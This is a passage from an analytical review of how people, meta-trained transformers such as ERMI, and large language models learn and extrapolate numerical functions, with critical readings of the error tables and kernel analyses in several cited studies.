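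By this measure, about 75 percent of the problems were linear, 12 percent exponential, 7 percent quadratic and 6 percent periodic. Most of the lines rose and had an intercept near zero. The percentages are approximate, partly because the quadratic formula, *ax*² + *c*, always turns at an input of zero, so a quadratic that turns elsewhere may have been counted as another type.

Jagadish and colleagues then meta-trained a transformer on these problems and called it ERMI, for ecologically rational meta-learned inference. They trained a comparison network in the same way on functions drawn from Lucas and colleagues' four types, using the weights that Lucas's team had set by hand.

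The proportions show how much evidence a learner with ERMI's prior would need before it expected a wave:

P(periodic | examples) / P(linear | examples) = (6/75) × P(examples | periodic) / P(examples | linear)

Linear and periodic functions become equally probable when the examples are 12.5 times as probable under a periodic function as under a linear one. With the weights that Villagrá and colleagues used, 8 for rising lines and 0.01 for periodic functions, the examples must be 800 times as probable. In an earlier example, each point that missed the best line by 0.3 made the line about 90 times less probable. If a periodic function fits these points exactly, it takes one such point to overcome the first prior and two to overcome the second.

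Suppose the only candidates for 9, 15, 21 are the line and the wave, which both fit exactly. At odds of 12.5 to 1 in favor of the line, the average prediction for the next number is 26.1, which the spreadsheet user from the first section would reject. If other evidence made the two equally probable, the average would be 21, which neither function gives. ERMI could not represent two separate likely values, because it describes each prediction with a single normal distribution. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the outputs into small ranges and having the network assign a probability to each.

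### Five findings about learning

Jagadish and colleagues tested ERMI on five established findings about people. The table gives its mean squared errors for four of them.

| Finding | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Rising lines are easier than falling lines | 0.526 | 0.934 |
| Functions that keep one direction are easier than those that change direction | 0.890 | 1.526 |
| Other functions are easier than periodic ones | 1.042 | 1.551 |
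| Interpolation is more accurate than extrapolation | 0.0017 | 0.0022 |

The fifth finding is that people learn rising lines faster than rising curves. However, the learning speeds the researchers report compare rising lines with falling lines. ERMI reached its lowest error after an average of 13.3 trials for rising lines and 14.2 for falling lines.

The first three rows are as expected from the training problems, since a network usually predicts best what it was trained on most. They are weak evidence for everyday problems in particular, because the hand-made weights also favor rising lines over everything else. The errors are also surprisingly large. The test functions had outputs between −1 and 1, so always answering zero would give an error of at most 1. Unless the researchers measured the errors on another scale, ERMI did worse than that on periodic functions.

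The last row comes from the rising line that Kwantes and Neal taught people in 2006. ERMI's error was 0.0043 below the training range and 0.0003 above it. ERMI therefore seems to have been more accurate above the training range than inside it, and its overall disadvantage in extrapolation came from inputs below that range.

### The underestimated line

Kwantes and Neal's participants had also underestimated the line mainly at low inputs. Jagadish and colleagues compared ERMI with the 14 people in the second experiment, who typed their predictions. The mean squared difference from the human answers was 0.0002 for ERMI and 0.00054 for the comparison network. On a scale from −1 to 1, these are typical distances of about 0.7 and 1.2 percent of the range. The researchers read the human answers off a published plot, and small reading errors could affect the comparison when both networks are this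 close.

ERMI's underestimates may come partly from how the researchers rescaled the values in each training problem to fill a fixed range. If they rescaled both inputs and outputs, every exact rising line became the same line, from the bottom left corner of the range to the top right. The comparison network's training used the same kind of rescaling.

A preference for this corner-to-corner line can produce underestimates mainly at low inputs. People learned the line 2.2*x* + 30. If inputs run from 0 to 100 and outputs from 0 to 250, as in the 1997 experiment, the corner-to-corner line is 2.5*x*, which is 30 units too low at an input of 0 and correct at 100. A network could therefore reproduce this human error because of the rescaling, regardless of what everyday relationships are like.

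### Curves drawn on paper

The largest comparison used drawings from Little and colleagues' *Function estimation*. In that study, 177 people received 24 scatter plots on paper, each from a fictional experiment, and drew the function they thought had caused the data. The points came from lines, quadratics and cubics with a little noise. In some plots the points filled the graph, and in others they occupied only its center, so people had to extrapolate to the edges.

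Jagadish and colleagues gave both networks the same points and measured the mean squared difference between each network's output and each person's curve. They did not adjust either network to fit these curves.

| Points in the graph | ERMI | Hand-made prior |
|---|---|---|
| Filled the graph | 0.0171 | 0.0256 |
| Only in the center | 0.0223 | 0.0424 |

ERMI was closer to people in both conditions, and its advantage was larger when people had to extrapolate. If the researchers' scale from −1 to 1 covered the full 7.5-centimeter height of the graphs, the typical distance in the second row was about 6 millimeters for ERMI and 8 millimeters for the comparison network. These figures are for the whole curve, including the part that runs through the points.

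The comparison network was at a serious disadvantage because nearly 99 percent of its training functions were lines and about 1 percent were quadratics, whereas two of the three types of function in the scatter plots were curves. Villagrá and colleagues had already found that a prior like this favors lines too strongly when people can see the data. ERMI may have done better only because about a quarter of its training problems were not lines. Training a network on a hand-made mixture with as many curves would test whether the everyday problems add anything else.

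### Does the environment explain the match?

Jagadish and colleagues conclude that adaptation to everyday problems is enough to explain much of how people learn functions. They support this with similar results in other areas. For example, when they meta-trained networks on generated category problems, six types of category had the same order of difficulty for the networks as for people. They also report that ERMI explained human data better than language models that were asked to do the tasks directly. This makes it less likely that ERMI succeeded only because language models imitate people's answers.

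But the training problems are a language model's description of everyday life, and nobody measured the calories and weights in them. The model learned from text that people wrote, so its numbers may reflect what people believe about a relationship, even where the belief is wrong. The result could resemble the chains of students, in which expectations outweighed the original data. People's expectations would shape the text, and through it the problems used to train a network that researchers then compare with people. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the data may already contain traces of human cognitive limits.

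The wording of the requests may also have mattered. The researchers introduced themselves to the language model as a psychologist who wanted to run a function-learning experiment, and asked for outputs that were predictable from the inputs. This wording could have favored tidy textbook relationships over the noisier ones people usually encounter.

Jagadish and colleagues checked how realistic the problems were by comparing them with 60 real datasets. Most of the datasets had several inputs, so the researchers kept only the input with the highest F-statistic in each. In the software they used, this statistic measures the strength of a linear relationship, so the selection favored linear functions.

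To separate the two explanations, researchers could meta-train one network on measured data and another on generated problems, both involving quantities that people are known to misjudge, such as exponential growth. If both networks underestimated growth as people do, the environment would be a good explanation. If only the second did, the error would probably have come from the text.

### Beyond the training distribution

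A network's predictions may also match people's on problems like those in its training and differ on others. The scatter-plot test may have included inputs outside ERMI's training range. Jagadish and colleagues give that range as −1 to 1 in one place, but in another they say it extended at most from −0.5 to 0.5. If the second description is right, ERMI's predictions for the outer parts of the graphs were partly default extrapolation.

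Training also gave ERMI less practice at extrapolation than at interpolation. The researchers shuffled the inputs within each problem, so after ten different inputs, the next new one had a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside their range. After 19, the chance was 1 in 10. Inputs that did fall outside the range were often only slightly beyond it.

### Rules and statistical patterns

Training on functions that follow a rule doesn't guarantee that a network learns the rule. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, using a game on a grid of 49 tiles. Players uncovered tiles one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as being symmetric or forming a rectangle.

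For each rule, the researchers also made boards with nearly the same statistics but without the rule. They trained a separate network to predict each tile from the others, then had it redraw random boards tile by tile. The new boards matched the rule-based boards in statistics such as how often neighboring tiles had the same color.

People did better on the boards that followed rules than on the matched boards, but meta-trained networks on average did the reverse. Three other network designs, including a transformer, gave the same overall result as the main network. Some networks trained only on rule boards even did better on matched boards, which they had never seen. However, the main network did better on the rule boards for rectangles and crosses, and people did about equally well on both kinds of board for symmetry.

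Kumar and colleagues point out that people already know about rectangles, and that boards produced by one network may be easier for another to learn. Still, the results show that a meta-trained network can fall well short of the ideal Bayesian learner, which would use the rule because the rule produced every training board. Similarly, a network trained on waves could learn that outputs fall after rising for a while without learning that they repeat exactly. Its predictions might look right for the next half cycle and then drift out of phase with the wave.

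### Variety and repetition in training

What a network learns also depends on how varied its training is. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2026, first online December 2025), Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield at Oxford compared 530 people with small transformers. Each trial showed a ring of seven images and seven numbers, with a copy of one image in the center. The correct answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Learners could discover this rule or memorize which number went with each image.

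Afterwards, one test used new images, so it could be solved only by using the rule. Another used familiar central images in rings that gave no useful information, so only memory could help. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on either test.

| Training | People, rule test | Transformers, rule test | People, memory test | Transformers, memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every central image different | 86% | almost 100% | 7% | about 10% |
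| Same central image on 139 of 150 trials | 17% | about 10% | 97% | almost 100% |

People and transformers therefore both needed varied trials to learn the rule and repetitive trials to memorize answers. When half the trials were varied and half were repetitive, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both strategies.

This matters for ERMI because its training ran for 250,000 rounds of 64 problems, which repeated each of the 10,000 problems about 1,600 times. Shuffling and rescaling made the repetitions less alike, and the researchers checked the network on problems they had held back. But a network trained this way could still partly rely on recognizing familiar problems instead of learning from the examples it is given.

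The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied images first did better on the rule test than those who started with repetition, and just as well on the memory test. Transformers lost the strategy they had learned first when the second kind of training began. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield caution against concluding from the similarities that people and transformers use the same algorithm. Li and colleagues found that people's expectations about functions also change with the functions they have already seen. A network trained on shuffled problems could end up with expectations similar to people's without showing how people acquire them.

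## Large language models as regressors and sequence extrapolators (2023 to 2026)

Jagadish and colleagues used a language model only to write problems for training another network, but researchers can also give the examples to the language model itself. A large language model is a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text, so it can continue a list of inputs and outputs written as text. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to learn the function in context, as a meta-learned network does. But nobody chose its training data to teach it about functions, so researchers have to infer its expectations about them from its answers.

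### Reading a prediction from text

A typical prompt contains an instruction to predict numbers, some pairs in the form "X: 3, Y: 0.12", and finally a new X with an empty Y. The number the model writes next is its prediction.

The model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to recover a full distribution over outputs. Suppose a model has seen the outputs 9, 15 and 21 for inputs 1, 2 and 3, and must predict the output for 4. If it gives "2" a probability of 0.9 as the first digit, "7" a probability of 0.8 after that, and the end of the number a probability of 0.95 after "27", then 27 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Without the end marker, the product would also include the probability of longer numbers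 that start with 27, such as 270 and 2,700. With decimals, the same multiplication gives the probability of a narrow range, such as 1.0 to 1.1. Dividing that probability by the width of the range gives a density that researchers can compare with a Gaussian process's. The recovered distribution can have two peaks, unlike the single normal distribution that ERMI produced.

Small changes to the prompt can have large effects on a language model's predictions. Requeima and colleagues got better predictions when they sorted the examples by their distance from the new input. Predictions got worse when the outputs covered a wider range or included negative numbers, because the model then had more characters to get right. So changing the units can make the same function harder for a language model to predict.

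The researcher must also decide whether to ask for several outputs separately or together. If the model writes them in one list, each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared the two methods in six models. Lists gave curves that were more coherent but less faithful to the examples. Separate answers also formed surprisingly coherent curves, although the model could not see its other answers. Its expectations about the function must have been fairly stable from one question to the next.

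### First results with GPT-3 and its successors

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 up to five linear functions in a row, with five input-output pairs from each. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 had a strong bias toward increasing functions with positive outputs, similar to people's, so they chose functions with slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100. GPT-3's errors shrank as it saw more pairs from one function, and as it saw more functions.

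To test what GPT-3 would predict before it was shown each function, the researchers prompted it for outputs at 20 evenly spaced inputs and fed its answers back as data. At first it produced rising functions. After being shown two falling functions, it produced falling ones, and after three, its intercepts had moved close to −100. Li and colleagues found the same kind of shift in people who had practiced on falling functions.

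GPT-3 also matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression on the first function, but this was an easy benchmark. The regression's prior put the intercept and slope near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, which made an intercept of −100 almost impossible. One sample prompt gives the outputs −209 for input 52 and −138 for input 18, and the task is to predict the output for input 60. A straight line through both points gives −226, while the regression, with the correct noise level, gives −254.

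Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote time series as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them (*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, 2023). The models had no training on forecasting, but did about as well as, or better than, models built and trained for it. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to biases toward simplicity and repetition, which suit series with seasonal cycles. A bias toward repetition would also distinguish these models from the ReLU and tanh networks described earlier, which cannot continue a wave indefinitely.

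GPT-4 could forecast worse than GPT-3 despite being the stronger model. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and to its poor estimates of its own uncertainty. They think the poor estimates probably came from the training that makes a model a better assistant. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, a 2025 study of forecasting by reasoning models, cautions in its survey of earlier work that prompting alone may not match models fine-tuned on a specialized kind of series.

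Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models 50 examples each and compared them with standard statistical methods. On a linear function with one useful input and two irrelevant ones, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14. Linear regression had 0.12, GPT-4 had 2.26, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had 5.32. The researchers also invented new functions that the models were unlikely to have seen, including a rising line with oscillations:

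*y* = *x* + 10 sin(5π*x*/100) + 10 cos(6π*x*/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. The models did worse on functions produced by random neural networks, which have no short formula.

These were mostly tests of interpolation. The examples and test inputs for the oscillating line were random numbers between 0 and 100, so only about 4 percent of test inputs fell outside the range of the 50 examples. The results also depend on the prompt and on how the model's answers are combined. Requeima and colleagues used the same function and model (Llama-2 7B) and reduced the average error from 3.14 to 0.84 by sorting the examples and taking the median of many answers.

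They also compared Mixtral 8×7B with a GP on 12 functions. Mixtral's average error was equal or lower on eight, including lines (0.05 versus 0.11 for the GP). It was higher on a sine wave, a wave inside a bell curve, a line plus a cosine, and an S-shaped curve. The GP used only a squared-exponential kernel, so the comparison did not test whether a language model could match a GP with linear and periodic kernel components.

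### The same points under different descriptions

Unlike a network that takes only numbers, a language model can use the name of a variable. Requeima and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B the same two points with different descriptions and had it continue the series for 50 steps. When they described the numbers as January temperatures in Montreal, about half of the predictions fell below zero, while for May the predictions were mostly above zero. For monthly rainfall in Singapore and San Diego, the continuations followed each city's real seasonal pattern, though the median for San Diego stayed too close to the two given points. When they described a share price that falls to zero on day 30, the predictions fell to zero on that day.

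This is extrapolation in the full sense, since nearly every prediction lay beyond the examples. It resembles how people predict a lifespan or a film's takings, but the researchers did not ask any people to continue these series. Predictions that match Singapore's rainfall records also reflect knowledge of Singapore more than any general expectation about functions.

Lei and Cooper varied the description more systematically by telling models what family of function the points came from. Naming the correct family improved predictions compared with calling the function unknown, and naming a wrong family made them worse. When the prompt called the function unknown, the models often produced straight lines or curves that steadily rose or fell.

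In one test, the model received two points with inputs between −5 and 5 and had to predict outputs for inputs from 10 to 10,000. For example, a line through (−1, 0.5) and (2, 0.8) reaches 10.6 at an input of 100, while any ordinary bell curve through them is practically zero there. The model's predictions stayed close to zero for all three bell curves tested and broadly followed the trend for all three lines.

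Lei and Cooper cite this test as evidence that a model's default trends can persist far outside the familiar range. But the prompt named the family, so the test shows that the model can apply a description at large inputs, not which continuation it would choose without one. For intended generalization, the ability to follow a description may be more useful than a good default, because a user who wants a particular continuation can often describe it.

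The models were also sensitive to the order of the examples. When Lei and Cooper revealed the same 20 points in different orders, the model's final predictions could differ, whereas a GP with a fixed kernel makes the same final predictions regardless of order. Byun and DeLosh found that people are sensitive to order too, but the models would match people in this respect only if the same orders helped both.

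### Functions drawn from known kernels

Akata and colleagues wanted a clearer standard for how well a language model learns a function. They drew functions from known Gaussian processes so they could work out how well a learner with the right expectations would do. Their main models were versions of Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers drew 200 functions from each of four kernels. Two were squared-exponential kernels, which produce very smooth curves, and two were Matérn kernels of order ½, which produce curves so jagged that they have no slope at any point. Each type had one kernel with a length scale of 1 and one with a length scale of 8. The researchers sampled each function at 50 random inputs between 0 and 29 and added noise to the outputs. The model saw between 0 and 49 examples and predicted the next output. Other versions of the task used functions with two,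 three or four input variables.

They compared each model's average error with two references. GP regression with the kernel that had generated the function served as the best achievable result. The nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the output of the closest example, represented pure memory. Its expected error at a distance *d* from the closest example is

√(2/π) × √(2*s*² + 2σ² − 2k(*d*))

where *s*² is the variance of the function, σ² is the variance of the noise, and k is the kernel.

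The Qwen-3 models' error was well below that of nearest-neighbor prediction and approached that of GP regression with more examples. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not improve significantly on the 14-billion one. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models fit functions instead of just retrieving earlier outputs.

The references are less informative than they look. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise, which gives the following expected errors.

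| Strategy | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Know the function exactly | 0.025 |
| Always answer zero | 0.036 |
| Copy a neighbor at almost the same input | 0.036 |
| Copy a neighbor too far away to be informative | 0.050 |

At these settings, a model that always answered zero would do at least as well as the nearest-neighbor rule. Beating that rule is therefore weak evidence of function learning, and only performance approaching that of GP regression is strong evidence. The researchers also say the outputs covered a range of about 1, which is wider than these variances would normally produce, so the actual scale may have been different.

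Two other results suggest the same thing. For functions with short length scales, the models beat GP regression after a few examples. No learner can beat a GP with the right kernel and settings on average, so this GP was probably not the ideal learner. Akata and colleagues found it particularly impressive that the models did about as well with four inputs as with one, but 49 examples are very sparse in four dimensions. Under the smoother squared-exponential kernel as they write it, the correlation between a new output and the closest example's output would typically be below 0.1. The best prediction is then close to zero, and a model could score well by staying near the average of the outputs it had seen.

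Other families of models did worse. Of the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the nearest-neighbor rule. The Gemma models did better than the Llama models, while the two Mistral models did very poorly, especially the larger one.

The experiment is also weak evidence about extrapolation, because the examples and test inputs came from the same range. With one input variable and *n* earlier examples, the chance that the next input falls outside the range of those examples is 2/(*n* + 1), which is 40 percent after four examples and 4 percent after 49. The average distance beyond that range shrinks from 4.8 units to 0.6. Akata and colleagues did not report results separately for inputs outside the range.

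### Which kernel fits the predictions

They then tested which kinds of functions the models were biased toward, using a version of the method that Wilson and colleagues had used on people. They scored each model's answers under a fixed list of candidate kernels, rather than adjusting a kernel's settings to fit the answers. They took the kernel with the highest average log-likelihood as the best description of the model's inductive bias.

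With one input, the answers of all three Qwen-3 models were most probable under the roughest kernel and least probable under the smoothest, even when the functions were smooth. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern.

Akata and colleagues warn that this result is subject to variance inflation, which gives rough kernels an advantage on any data. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel both predict 0.10, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10. If the language model answers 0.16, that answer is 15 times as probable under the rough kernel. Any answer more than about 0.04 from 0.10 favors the rough kernel. A language model that is biased toward smooth functions but gives slightly noisy answers will therefore appear to be biased toward rough ones.

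To correct for this, they assumed that every answer contains some extra noise, and replaced the likelihood with

N(answer; *m*, *v* + τ²)

where *m* and *v* are the candidate's predicted mean and variance. They estimated a single value of τ² from all the answers and candidates together. If τ is 0.1 in the example, the answer of 0.16 slightly favors the smooth candidate.

After the correction, the models' answers were sometimes more probable under smoother kernels, depending on which functions the models had been shown. The results therefore no longer supported a general preference for rough kernels, though they still showed a preference for short length scales, at least among the squared-exponential kernels. Outside the training range, the predictions of a learner with a short length scale would soon return to its mean.

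The uncorrected averages also seem to depend heavily on a few bad answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average log-likelihood under the smoothest candidate was about −6,390, which implies a root-mean-square error of about 113 of the candidate's standard deviations. With errors that large, some answers were probably wildly wrong or the candidate was far too confident.

Akata and colleagues also report that the models' bias moved toward smoother functions when there were more inputs, but their results suggest a simpler explanation. With four inputs, the average log-likelihood per answer was −0.88 under the roughest kernel and −0.75 under the smoothest. The candidate GPs had a prior variance of 1, so an answer close to zero would score −0.92 before they had learned anything. They had therefore learned very little from the examples, and the smoothest one probably scored highest because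 its predictions were slightly narrower.

Akata and colleagues contrast the models' apparent bias toward rough functions with people's preference for smooth ones. This comparison is best treated as a hypothesis. They tested no people, and the human evidence they cite comes from ratings of how predictable scatter plots look, not from predictions scored in this way. They also left out periodic and compositional kernels, which Schulz and colleagues had found important for describing people.

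### What fine-tuning changed

In the final experiment, Akata and colleagues tested whether further training could change these expectations. They trained small sets of added weights on functions from the smoother squared-exponential kernel and left the original weights unchanged. One method was supervised fine-tuning, which makes the digits of the correct output more probable. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the ones with smaller errors more probable.

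Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on new functions closer to those of GP regression. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the answers under the kernel used for training, after 2,000 training steps. Values closer to zero are better.

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth functions | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
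| 8 billion, rough functions | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth functions | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, rough functions | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Supervised fine-tuning worsened the fit on rough functions, which were not part of the training, while reinforcement learning improved it. Akata and colleagues suggest that models partly memorize the examples in supervised training but learn something more general from reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter model complicates this account, because supervised training slightly worsened its fit even on smooth functions.

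Fine-tuning can improve a model's fit to the training kernel without changing its expectations about functions. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B made its answers more probable under every candidate kernel, which the researchers think happened because the answers became less noisy. Less noise could also explain part of the change in Qwen-3.

### People and o1-mini in the number game

The number game comes closer to a direct comparison with people. A learner sees one or more numbers that belong to an unknown concept, such as 2, 4 and 6, and decides which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong too. This is not function learning, because the answers are yes or no, but here too the examples fit more than one answer. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, December 2025) compared published human answers for 255 sets of examples with answers from o1-mini, an OpenAI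 reasoning model from 2024. At least nine people had judged each number, and the researchers ran the model ten times.

They analyzed both with a Bayesian model that considers two kinds of concept. Some are rules, such as even numbers, primes and multiples of 5. Others are intervals, such as 20 to 30, which represent similarity by grouping nearby numbers. The model gives more weight to small concepts that fit the examples, because each example is more probable when the concept contains fewer numbers. For the examples 2 and 8, there are six powers of 2 from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so the examples are (50/6)², or about 69, times as probable under powers of 2 as under even numbers. The model then averages the predictions of all concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

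One setting is the prior share given to rules rather than intervals. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, and a value of 1 gives similarity no weight. When people saw two close numbers, such as 10 and 3, they were less likely to accept a number the further it was from the examples. The answers from o1-mini did not show this gradual decline.

People and o1-mini differed most when they saw a single example. People who saw only 15 accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. With four examples, the Bayesian model fit o1-mini's answers about as well as it fit people's.

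Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average distance between the model's predictions and the real answers, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

| Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prior for rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Fitted share of rules | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No preference for small concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
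| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the concept that best explains the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fitted o1-mini best and people worst. It has no prior, so after one example it selects the smallest concept that contains that example, which is the number alone. Like o1-mini, it therefore does not generalize from 15.

People seem to average, but this may be partly because the data pool some people who take 15 to mean multiples of 5 with others who take it to mean numbers near 15. Ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times, so we would expect them to vary less than answers from ten people. Comparing the model with individual people would show how much of the difference remains without pooling.

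The results also may not apply to other language models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3 8B gave less structured answers than o1-mini and generalized less. Newer models may also behave differently.

### Direct answers and longer reasoning

In most of the regression experiments, researchers told the model to write only a number. Lei and Cooper did this because they wanted the model's quick judgments. A model that first reasons at length could notice a pattern, test it against the examples and calculate the next value, so its extrapolations might be quite different.

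A model's verbal account of a function does not reliably match the values it predicts. When Lei and Cooper asked models to describe the same points in words, some called the pattern unclear, or even falling, although their numerical predictions rose in a nearly straight line. Vacareanu and colleagues likewise found that the reasons a model gave for a prediction sometimes did not match the number it predicted.

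Reasoning can also lead a model to a rule that isn't there. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) asked language models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, to identify the regularity in each of 724 number series. Some series followed a simple rule, while others broke one slightly. For example, 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 would double and change sign at every step if the third number were 12. The study concluded that language models tend to perceive order where none exists. People often do the same, so this error alone does not make a model less humanlike. In the example above, a user would want the model to continue with −96 if the 11 was a typo, but not if it was intended.

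If a model runs code, the program determines the extrapolation. Code that fits a quadratic to the arch from the 1997 experiment will follow the arch exactly at a dose of 90, and code that fits a line to the last few points will come close to the students' average. The model's inductive bias then lies in its choice of formula, so researchers could study it by recording those choices.

### Which next term is the intended one

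A model can also extrapolate a number sequence by using the differences between terms, for example continuing 9, 15, 21 with 27 by adding 6. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) swapped internal signals between different inputs and found evidence that LLaMA calculates the difference between neighboring terms, stores it, and retrieves it later to predict the next term. LLaMA seems to have learned from text to use differences, whereas Segert and Cohen had to build them into their transformer.

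Other sequences depend on knowledge. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a test for language models in the tradition of the psychologist Louis Thurstone's letter series from 1937. A model must supply the intended next terms of a sequence, which may be numbers or words. Continuing "William I, William II, Henry I" requires recalling the monarchs of England, which the test counts as a legitimate way to answer.

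To judge when a sequence has a clear continuation, the test considers how the length of a description grows with the number of terms, *L*:

- A rule that covers everything, such as "the odd numbers", stays the same length.
- A rule with exceptions at particular positions grows in proportion to log *L* if new exceptions keep appearing.
- A plain list of the terms grows in proportion to *L*.

A complete rule therefore becomes the shortest description once the sequence is long enough. Suppose that a rule takes 20 units to describe and each listed term takes 4. After three terms, a list that includes the next one takes 16 units, less than the rule. After six terms, it takes 28, more than the rule. A list can end with any number, so while the list is the shortest description, there is no basis for preferring one continuation.

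By this standard, the sequence 9, 15, 21 may be too short to have a clear answer, yet most people would immediately say 27 because they share an expectation about what someone who writes those numbers probably means. A model trained on people's writing could have learned that expectation. The best test would be to give the model short sequences like this one and ask the people who wrote them whether they accept its answers.
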